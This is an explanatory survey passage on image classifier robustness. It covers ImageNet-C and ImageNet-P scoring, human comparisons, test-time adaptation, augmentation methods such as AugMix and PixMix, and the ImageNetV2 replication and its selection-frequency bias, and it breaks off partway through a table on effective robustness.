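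The 2019 paper also introduced ImageNet-P, which measures whether a network's predictions are stable. Each sequence starts with one photograph and changes it slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding it sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the chance that the network's prediction changes between neighbouring frames or, for noise, between the clean picture and a noisy one. The flip rate is this probability divided by AlexNet's. ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% when the scale of the picture changed gradually. The flip rate does not depend on whether the predictions are correct, so it can rank networks differently from mCE. VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better average flip rate, 66.9 against 72.8.

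### People and networks on degraded pictures

Hendrycks and Dietterich called the supposedly superhuman classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman". They did not test people on ImageNet-C, but others had compared people and networks on similar pictures.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. They excluded the data of one participant, who scored only 8% on clean pictures. The others saw each test photograph at its strongest blur or noise first, then in clearer versions until they got it right, so that they could not rely on memory of a clear copy. The researchers gave three networks the same test. People and networks were about equally accurate on clean pictures, but people were far more accurate on distorted ones, even when the networks had been trained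 on the same type of distortion. At high distortion, the networks without this training classified most pictures as one or two breeds.

The test used only 200 photographs, which participants viewed on their own screens. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) found that people were more robust than neural networks to noise and reduced contrast. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended this work in a much larger laboratory study. It collected 82,880 answers on twelve kinds of distortion, with only three to six people in each experiment. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of noise that limited further processing in the brain, and participants chose from 16 broad categories such as "dog" or "car".

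People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly ahead when contrast was low, and further ahead on noise, blur and rotation. As the distortion grew, the networks' errors became concentrated in fewer categories. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture "bottle", while people still spread their answers fairly evenly across the categories.

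One explanation is that people have seen more bad pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by training networks from scratch on distorted images. These networks beat people on the exact distortion they had trained on, but the improvement did not carry over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to a person. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich had similarly found in 2016 that training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for others.

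These results are the best argument for the rule against training on the test corruptions, because a network's score on corruptions it has trained on may be almost no guide to how it will handle a new one. They also show why the benchmark needs many corruptions, since a remedy for one can make others worse. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal program on pictures before classifying them, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the program also smoothed away detail in pictures that had no noise. Adversarial training also helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. Researchers later had more success training on varied mixtures of altered images.

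### Adapting to a corruption that lasts

On ImageNet-C, a network cannot use the images it has already seen to adapt to a corruption, even if it classifies 50,000 foggy photographs in a row. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) objected that many real systems can adapt because they encounter the same corruption repeatedly. Examples include a car in a sandstorm, a factory camera with a dirty lens and a hospital scanner.

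Their remedy uses batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks at the time. For each internal feature, the network subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both estimated from the training images. Later layers depend on this common scale. Fog or noise shifts the features, so the stored values no longer fit. Schneider and colleagues updated them using the corrupted pictures, which requires no labels and no retraining:

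$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of new pictures and $N$ sets how much weight the training data keep. With $N = 16$ and eight new pictures, the new mean gets one third of the weight. The variance is updated the same way.

ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 71.4 when it adapted to a single image, to 65.0 with eight, and to 62.2 with all the images that shared a corruption and severity. Adapting to the full set raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 50.7%, recovering almost a third of the accuracy lost to corruption. Every family of networks tested improved, typically by about ten points of mCE. The corruptions had evidently left much of the useful information in the network but changed its scale. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also reports large gains from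 this kind of update.

The gain depends on the corruption staying the same. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, adaptation reduced the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Adaptation also didn't help a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and it made a larger version slightly worse. The objection is therefore strong for a fixed camera or a long storm, but weak for a service that receives photographs from many people. Schneider and colleagues proposed reporting scores with and without adaptation, which would cover both situations.

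Researchers now commonly use the benchmark to evaluate this approach, called test-time adaptation. *Mint* (2025) applies it to models that link pictures with text, and *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tests it on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

### Whether ImageNet-C still separates models

*DINOv3* (2025) reports what appears to be the best published score, 19.6 (lower is better), for an image model with seven billion parameters trained on unlabeled images. Eight other large models in the same comparison scored between 22.7 and 40.0, although all nine were within five percentage points of one another on clean ImageNet. Two of them, PEcore and SigLIP 2, differed by only 0.2 points on clean images but scored 22.7 and 30.0 on ImageNet-C. The benchmark therefore still separates strong models better than clean accuracy does.

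The meaning of the differences is less clear. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar faults, because models now train on huge collections of web pictures that already include blur, noise and compression. They easily found pictures in LAION, one such collection, that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions. A high score may therefore reflect training on the test corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had tried to prevent. Li and colleagues also report that scores are levelling off, but they used a version with 16 broad categories, which is easier than choosing among 1,000.

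Their replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They compared 58 models with 19 people tested in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best people on three distortions and did far better on the other three, although people still beat every model on the strongest version of one. This largely reverses the human advantage of 2017 and 2018. The models still made different mistakes from people, so they had probably not learned to see as people do.

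Researchers also disagree about whether to test on severity 5, the strongest level of corruption. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out because the object is often too obscured to recognise, while much of the work on adaptation uses only that level. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be unavoidable. Newer collections add other corruptions, with ten in ImageNet-C̄ and twelve based on three-dimensional scenes in ImageNet-3DCC. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses both collections alongside ImageNet-C, and *Later Is Better* (2026) describes them as harder than ImageNet-C.

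The scoring method is now also used for models that answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) calculates mCE over 49 corruptions and again finds that models with higher accuracy on uncorrupted pictures tend to have better mCE. The ranking changes when models are instead scored on how much of the benefit of seeing the picture they lose to corruption.

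## Data augmentation as a defence: from AugMix to PixMix

Training networks on a few expected corruptions had not prepared them for new ones. Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training examples, protects against unforeseen corruptions only if what a network learns from one set of alterations also helps it handle others. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tried more varied and stranger alterations in the hope of achieving this.

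### Texture bias and Stylized ImageNet

One of these alterations came out of a study of what image networks respond to, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018). It tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image networks of the time. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, nearly all with a shape from one category and a texture from another. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64%.

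Ten people and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture, with AlexNet doing so 57.1% of the time, GoogLeNet 68.8%, ResNet-50 77.9% and VGG-16 82.8%. When the researchers told ten other people to ignore the shape, those people still often chose the shape.

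Texture is an effective shortcut on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, still reached 70% top-five accuracy. To remove the shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized ImageNet, in which every photograph is repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. The small-patch network reached only 10% top-five accuracy on this dataset, even after training on the new images. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape in 81% of its cue-conflict decisions, compared with 22% after training on ordinary ImageNet.

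To the researchers' surprise, the ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures also beat the ordinary one on nearly all the distortions from their earlier human experiments. They attributed this to noise, rain and snow disturbing textures more than shapes. The results on ImageNet-C were less clear.

| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error (mCE; lower is better) |
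|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network that had switched to relying on shape did slightly worse on corrupted pictures than the ordinary one, although its accuracy was also much lower to begin with. Only training on both kinds of picture brought a clear gain.

*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tests whether a preference for shape explains why training on repainted pictures helps with corruptions. Training first on edge maps, which are outlines computed from photographs, also made networks favour shape but did not consistently help with corruptions. Repainted pictures may therefore help simply because they make the training data more varied, with the preference for shape mostly a by-product.

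Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in the cue-conflict images covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. They instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs. With the texture smoothed away, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. It kept only 28% when they cut each photograph into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes such as an ear or a wheel. Twenty human participants kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled photographs.

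The two studies measure different things. A network may follow texture when the cues disagree and still manage without it when it is missing.

### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, dropped the paintings and used simple operations, such as rotating a picture, shifting it, posterising it (reducing the number of brightness levels) or solarising it (inverting the bright pixels). For each training picture, the program does the following:

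1. It picks one to three operations at random and applies them one after another. It does this three times, which gives three altered copies, each the product of its own "chain" of operations.
2. It averages the three copies, using random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. It blends the average with the original picture $x$, using another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.

In symbols,

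$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Suppose the first chain rotates the picture, the second shifts and posterises it, and the third solarises, rotates and shifts it. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $m$ is 0.4. At one pixel position, the original has brightness 0.60 and the three copies have 0.50, 0.70 and 0.20. The weighted average of the copies is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.50. The final value is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.54. The program does the same at every other pixel, with the same weights.

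Long chains of operations give more variety, but they can quickly make a picture unrecognisable. Mixing avoids this by averaging the results of several short chains and blending in some of the original, which adds variety without changing the picture too much.

The program runs the procedure twice to get two different versions of each picture, and the network gives its class probabilities for the original and both versions. Training then adds a penalty for disagreement among these three sets of probabilities, called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With $M$ as their average,

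$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M] + \text{KL}[p_{1}\|M] + \text{KL}[p_{2}\|M]\big)$$

where $\text{KL}[p\|M] = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{M(y)}$ measures how far $p$ is from the average. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.8 for the first version and 0.4 for the second. The average is 0.7, and the penalty is about 0.11. If the second version had received 0.85, the penalty would be about 0.007, and if all three probabilities were equal it would be zero. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a multiple of this penalty, so the network has to give the right answer and also give nearly the same probabilities for all three pictures.

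AugMix took its operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the combination of alterations with the best accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues left out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which masks part of the picture) because these might overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions. They also used no noise or blur.

On CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10, AugMix reduced the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%, while adversarial training reduced it only to 27.2%. On ImageNet, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The starting mCE is higher than the 76.7 in the earlier study. Training details differ between papers, so gains are best compared within a single paper. AugMix reduced error on all 15 corruptions, including fog and contrast, on which adversarial training increases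 error. Adding Stylized ImageNet lowered the mCE further, to 64.9, but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

AugMix also improved calibration. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average RMS calibration error, a measure of the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, from 5.7% to 3.6% on clean images and from 23.0% to 8.5% on corrupted ones.

Most of the benefit came from variety. In one network, applying a single random chain to each picture reduced the CIFAR-10-C error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency penalty reduced it to 11.2%. Further mixing with Mixup, a method that blends two training pictures and their labels, raised the error to 13.3%.

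### DeepAugment and ImageNet-R

A program had produced every corruption in these tests, so Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected new test pictures in *The Many Faces of Robustness* to find out whether the gains extended to changes that nobody had simulated. Their best-known collection, ImageNet-R (short for "renditions"), has 30,000 pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings, toys, tattoos, origami and embroidery. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept only photographs, so these styles should be new to a network trained on ImageNet. The researchers also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, pictures of shopfronts from Google StreetView, and clothing photographs that vary in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden.

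They also introduced a new augmentation method, DeepAugment, which passes each training picture through a network that turns one image into another, such as one built for image compression. During this pass, the program randomly damages the network, for example by setting some of its internal values to zero or reversing their signs. The resulting pictures are recognisable but distorted in far more varied ways than rotations or shifts allow. Even networks with random, untrained weights produced useful distortions.

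Hendrycks and colleagues then tested four claims from the literature about what makes networks robust. The table simplifies their findings on whether each method helped.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Blurry photographs | ImageNet-R | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-attention (layers that link distant parts of a picture) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Diverse data augmentation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
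| Pretraining on more labelled pictures | Yes | Yes | No | No |

ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and 63.9% on ImageNet-R. AugMix reduced the ImageNet-R error to 58.9%, DeepAugment to 57.8%, and the two together to 53.2%. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled photographs reduced it only to 62.8%. Augmentation often distorts textures, so the researchers took its success on ImageNet-R as support for the texture-bias explanation.

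Augmentation did little to help networks recognise shopfronts in a different country. A network trained on pictures of North American shops from 2019 had an error rate of 27.2% on similar pictures, and did almost as well on pictures from earlier years or an older camera. On French shops the error rate was 56.7%. AugMix reduced it to 55.4%, but DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French shops have different architecture and storefront designs, which rotating or posterising pictures of North American shops does not reproduce.

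No method consistently helped across all the shifts, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommended testing on several at once. They also found that methods such as augmentation can help with natural changes, though only with changes in style and blur. They therefore rightly rejected the general claim, based partly on rebuilt ImageNet data, that such methods cannot help with natural changes.

### PixMix

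Improving one kind of reliability can make another worse. Some augmentation methods, for example, make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) sought a method to improve several safety measures together. They argued that earlier methods lacked organised structure, and that adding noise makes pictures more random without making them more complex in this sense.

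PixMix takes its structure from 14,230 fractals from the art website DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualisations, images that strongly activate particular neurons in a network. The program starts with a training picture and, half of the time, applies an ordinary operation to it. It then does zero to four rounds of mixing. Each round blends the current picture, by addition or multiplication, with either a newly altered copy of the original or one of the fractals or visualisations. The label stays the same, so a bird blended with a fractal is still labelled "bird".

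These results are for CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Outlier Exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated pictures. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar picture a higher score than a random familiar one.

| Measure | Ordinary training | AugMix | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean pictures | 21.3% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |
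| Error on corrupted pictures | 50.0% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 30.5% |
| Changed predictions between similar frames | 10.7% | 6.5% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| Error under attack | 96.8% | 95.6% | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| Calibration error on corrupted pictures | 31.2% | 18.8% | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| AUROC for unfamiliar pictures (higher is better) | 77.7% | 84.9% | 90.3% | 89.3% |

On ImageNet, PixMix reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 78.2 to 65.8 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.6%. Stylized ImageNet had a lower error rate on ImageNet-R (58.5%, against 60.1% for PixMix), but it raised the clean error.

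Hendrycks and colleagues describe PixMix as the first method to improve all the safety measures. But in their own results for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, AugMix also improved every measure, even though they ran it without its consistency penalty to save memory. PixMix's advantage is its larger gains, especially in calibration.

Two of the improvements are also less useful than they look. A network that is wrong on 92.9% of attacked pictures has almost no protection, and on ImageNet the same attack reduced every method's accuracy to zero. The detection scores are averages over several kinds of unfamiliar input, some very easy to detect. In a separate test on networks that recognise types of scene, PixMix raised the average AUROC from 64.2% to 87.6%, largely because it detected random noise and computer-generated blobs perfectly. On photographs of scene types missing from the training data, the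 score rose only from 61.5% to 62.3%.

The fractals and visualisations account for only part of the benefit. When the program mixed in only altered copies of the same picture, the CIFAR-100 corruption error was 34.1%, already far below 50.0%. The fractals and visualisations mattered more for calibration, where they reduced the error from 15.5% to 8.1%.

### Resemblance between training and test

When AugMix overlays several shifted copies of an image, the result looks a lot like motion blur, even though AugMix does not use motion blur itself. A rule against using the test corruptions does not prevent such resemblances. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked how much of the progress on ImageNet-C came from them.

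They first needed a measure of resemblance. For any alteration $t$, they calculated $f(t)$, the average change that it causes in the internal features of an ordinary network. Then they drew 100,000 random examples $a$ of an augmentation method and found the one closest to the average effect of corruption $c$:

$$d = \min_{a}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}\,[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

They used the closest example because a network needs only a few relevant ones. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

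Mintun and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 networks on all 512 combinations of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, distance and error had a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly), so a smaller distance tended to go with a lower error. Brightness was an exception, with little correlation. Combinations that included solarising were much closer to impulse noise, since both produce bright pixels, but hardly any closer to motion blur.

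If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To check, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten that were least like those in ImageNet-C but equally hard, on average, for an ordinary network. These ten form ImageNet-C̄, mentioned earlier. The table gives the reduction in ResNet-50's error rate in percentage points, calculated from their results. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to a square patch of each training picture.

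| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, which trains on a type of noise found in ImageNet-C, lost nearly all of its benefit, while AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half. Five other models that did not depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the smaller gains were not simply due to harder corruptions. The objection is therefore right about the size of the gains on ImageNet-C, but broad methods do improve robustness beyond it. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this is because a wide range of alterations is more likely to include something similar to a new corruption. They recommend tuning methods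 on one set of corruptions and testing them on a dissimilar set.

PixMix came later and reduced the error rate on ImageNet-C̄ from 61.0% to 44.3%. Its largest gains were on concentric waves (from 86% to 48%), waves of a single frequency (80% to 47%) and cloudy "plasma" patterns (77% to 48%). It gained only seven points on a checkerboard pattern and four on refraction. Fractals and feature visualisations are full of ripples and swirls, so their resemblance to the wave and plasma patterns may explain part of this success too.

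### Augmentation and web-scale training

Models that learn from huge web collections get much of this variety without any augmentation. In an early sign of this, pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures reduced a ResNeXt-101's error rate on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, a much larger gain than any augmentation method achieved. But Instagram is full of artistic pictures of objects, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether ImageNet-R was still unfamiliar to that network.

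Li and colleagues describe the same problem for later models. They measured a distance of about 40 between the web collection LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and the artificial distortions they designed to replace ImageNet-C, using a standard measure of the difference between image collections. The resemblance objection therefore also applies to web-scale training, where the corruptions in the training data are even harder to list than those in an augmentation program.

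It is less clear how much deliberate augmentation adds to a model that has already seen so many kinds of picture. Recent evidence for augmentation comes mainly from training on smaller collections. In 2026, *Suppress and Diversify* still called augmentation a dominant approach to corruption robustness, and cited newer methods that combine several augmentations in an ensemble of networks. In the shuffling test by Burgert and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy, compared with 28% for the ordinary version. They think improved augmentation is probably part of the reason, along with longer training and stronger regularisation (discouraging a network from memorising its training data).

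Developers who train on specialised images also have to choose alterations that leave the correct label unchanged. The AugMix paper gives the example of a colour change that makes one kind of bird look like another. The risk may be greater outside everyday photography. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images depended most on colour, and that networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than other networks did.

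## ImageNetV2: rebuilding a famous test set and finding lower accuracy

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. They often chose the model settings that scored best on those images, so the published scores may have overstated how well the models would do on new images. Recht and colleagues tested this by collecting new images from the same sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

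### Repeating the collection

The CIFAR-10 pictures come from Tiny Images, a much larger collection organised by keyword. Each class mixes pictures from several keywords, and Recht and colleagues kept the same mix in their new test set. The creators of CIFAR-10 had paid students to check the labels, so two graduate students among the co-authors checked the new ones. The new set, called CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 pictures.

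For ImageNet, the researchers searched Flickr and took only photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals, because objects such as cars and mobile phones had changed in appearance. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the name and definition of a class, and selected the pictures that showed it. At least ten workers judged each picture. Every grid included some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could compare how workers judged old and new ones. After removing mislabeled pictures by hand, the researchers had ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 pictures with ten for each of the 1,000 classes.

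Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
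| **ImageNet** | | | |
| PNASNet, the best network tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

The models' ranking hardly changed. ResNet-152 came 21st on both versions of ImageNet, and AlexNet came 64th on both. But accuracy fell by the equivalent of about five years of progress. PNASNet's top-5 accuracy dropped from 96% on the original test set to 90% on the new one, which is between the winning scores of the 2013 and 2014 ImageNet competitions.

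### Three possible causes

Let $S$ be the original test set and $S'$ the new one, drawn from distributions $D$ and $D'$, and let $L$ be a model's error rate on each. The increase in error then splits into three parts:

$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_D - L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_D)}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{D'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

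The generalization gap is the part of the accuracy difference caused by random sampling of the test images. With 10,000 images, it is very unlikely to exceed two percentage points, so it cannot explain an 11-point drop.

The adaptivity gap is the effect of overfitting to the test set. If developers keep settings that happen to suit the pictures in $S$, the error on $S$ will be lower than on other pictures from the same source. The distribution gap arises if the new pictures differ systematically from the old ones, despite the effort to match them.

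The drop in one model's accuracy cannot show which of these two gaps is responsible, but a comparison of many models can help. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same pictures, so overfitting should have inflated their scores the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set would then have brought less than one point on the new one, and a line fitted through the models' scores would have a slope below 1. Recht and colleagues found slopes above 1:

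$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

For ResNet-152, the ImageNet line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, close to the measured 67.0%. Because the newer models lost fewer points than the older ones, Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting was an unlikely cause and that the distribution gap was probably the main one. They acknowledged that the slope would look the same if tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

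The slope also depends on the scale. The straight line fits badly at low accuracies, giving 18.8% for Fisher vectors instead of the measured 24.1%. Recht and colleagues got a better fit by converting each accuracy to the probit scale with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the bell-curve function used earlier for errors in noise. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

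They offered a simple model of why this might work. Suppose each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier therefore drops by the same amount on the probit scale. The five ImageNet models in the table come close, dropping by between 0.31 and 0.36. A constant drop on this scale equals more percentage points near 50% accuracy than near 80%, so pictures that were harder for every model would be enough to produce a slope above 1. The slope does not show that the later models were more robust, but it does count against severe overfitting, because even on the probit scale the newest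 models lost only slightly more than AlexNet.

Recht and colleagues also tried re-tuning the models and training them on part of the new test set, but neither explained the size of the drop. Training on attacked images did not help either, since the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained this way lay almost exactly on the same line as the other models.

### Selection frequency

A picture's selection frequency is the share of Mechanical Turk workers who selected it as an example of its class. Pictures with high selection frequencies tend to be clear and typical. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, using a different rule to choose the pictures for each version.

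| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Only pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most-selected pictures in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule for filtering photographs changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the full range among the tested convolutional networks that were more accurate than AlexNet. An accuracy figure for "ImageNet photographs" therefore means little unless the reader knows how people filtered them.

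Researchers usually mean the matched version when they refer to ImageNetV2. Its average selection frequency was 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.71 measured for the original pictures. It should therefore have been no harder, which made the accuracy drop of nearly 12 points puzzling.

### How noisy measurements made the new pictures harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained most of the drop in accuracy. Only about ten workers saw each picture, so the measured selection frequency is a noisy estimate of the share who would select the picture if a very large number of workers saw it. This noise does not cancel out when researchers use the measured frequencies to match two collections that differ to begin with.

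Suppose there are only two types of picture, clear and unclear. Workers select clear pictures 90% of the time and unclear ones 50% of the time. Of 1,000 candidates from Flickr, 200 are clear and 800 are unclear. The ImageNet pictures have already been through a selection, so out of 1,000, 800 are clear and 200 are unclear. If ten workers judge each picture, the chance that exactly eight select it is 19.4% for a clear picture and 4.4% for an unclear one.

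| Pictures that eight of ten workers selected | Clear | Unclear | True average selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Flickr | 39 | 35 | 71% |
| From ImageNet | 155 | 9 | 88% |

Although all of these pictures have a measured frequency of 80%, almost half of the Flickr pictures are unclear ones that scored that high by chance. A researcher who pairs each ImageNet picture with a Flickr picture of the same measured frequency will therefore end up with a harder test set.

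Using more workers per picture reduces the problem but never fully removes it. In one version of a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, a share $n/(n+4)$ of a new set built with $n$ workers per picture has the intended selection frequencies, and the rest has those of the unfiltered Flickr pool. The effectively unfiltered share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40.

Recht and colleagues could not have found the mistake in their original measurements, because they had already used those measurements to choose the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins look rigged from those flips, and only flipping them again would show that they are fair.

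They therefore asked 40 new workers to judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test set and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the researchers paid more and accepted only workers with good records. The order had also reversed, and the new pictures were now clearly harder. A check on the original data, which avoids any difference between the two groups of workers, supported the explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

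They then estimated how accurate the models would be on new pictures with the same true selection frequencies as the original ones. Reweighting the pictures by the new measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The new measurements are also slightly noisy, and correcting for that reduced the drop to 4.6 or 3.6 points, depending on the statistical method. They prefer the 3.6-point estimate, which has an uncertainty of plus or minus 1.5 points. Some of this unexplained drop may come from workers who are generally more willing to select pictures than others, or from changes over the years in how people interpret the task. The rest could be overfitting or some other difference between the pictures.

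The correction also lowered the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09). We can therefore no longer be confident that newer models lose fewer points, which was the strongest form of the argument against overfitting. But a slope of about 1 still means that almost all the progress on the original test set carried over to new pictures.

### Effective robustness

The results gave researchers a new way to judge whether a method makes models more robust. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on new pictures so well that a method that raises both may have done nothing for robustness in particular. ImageNet-C had presented the same difficulty, since later networks did better on corrupted pictures mostly because they did better on all pictures.

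Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare two models. Model A has an accuracy of 80% on the standard test set and 75% on shifted data. Model B has 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points where A loses only 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, the researchers fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 standard models, which gives the accuracy on shifted data to expect from a model with a given standard accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model $f$ exceeds that expectation:

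$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Taking the ImageNet line from Recht and colleagues as the baseline, for illustration, gives these values:

| | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
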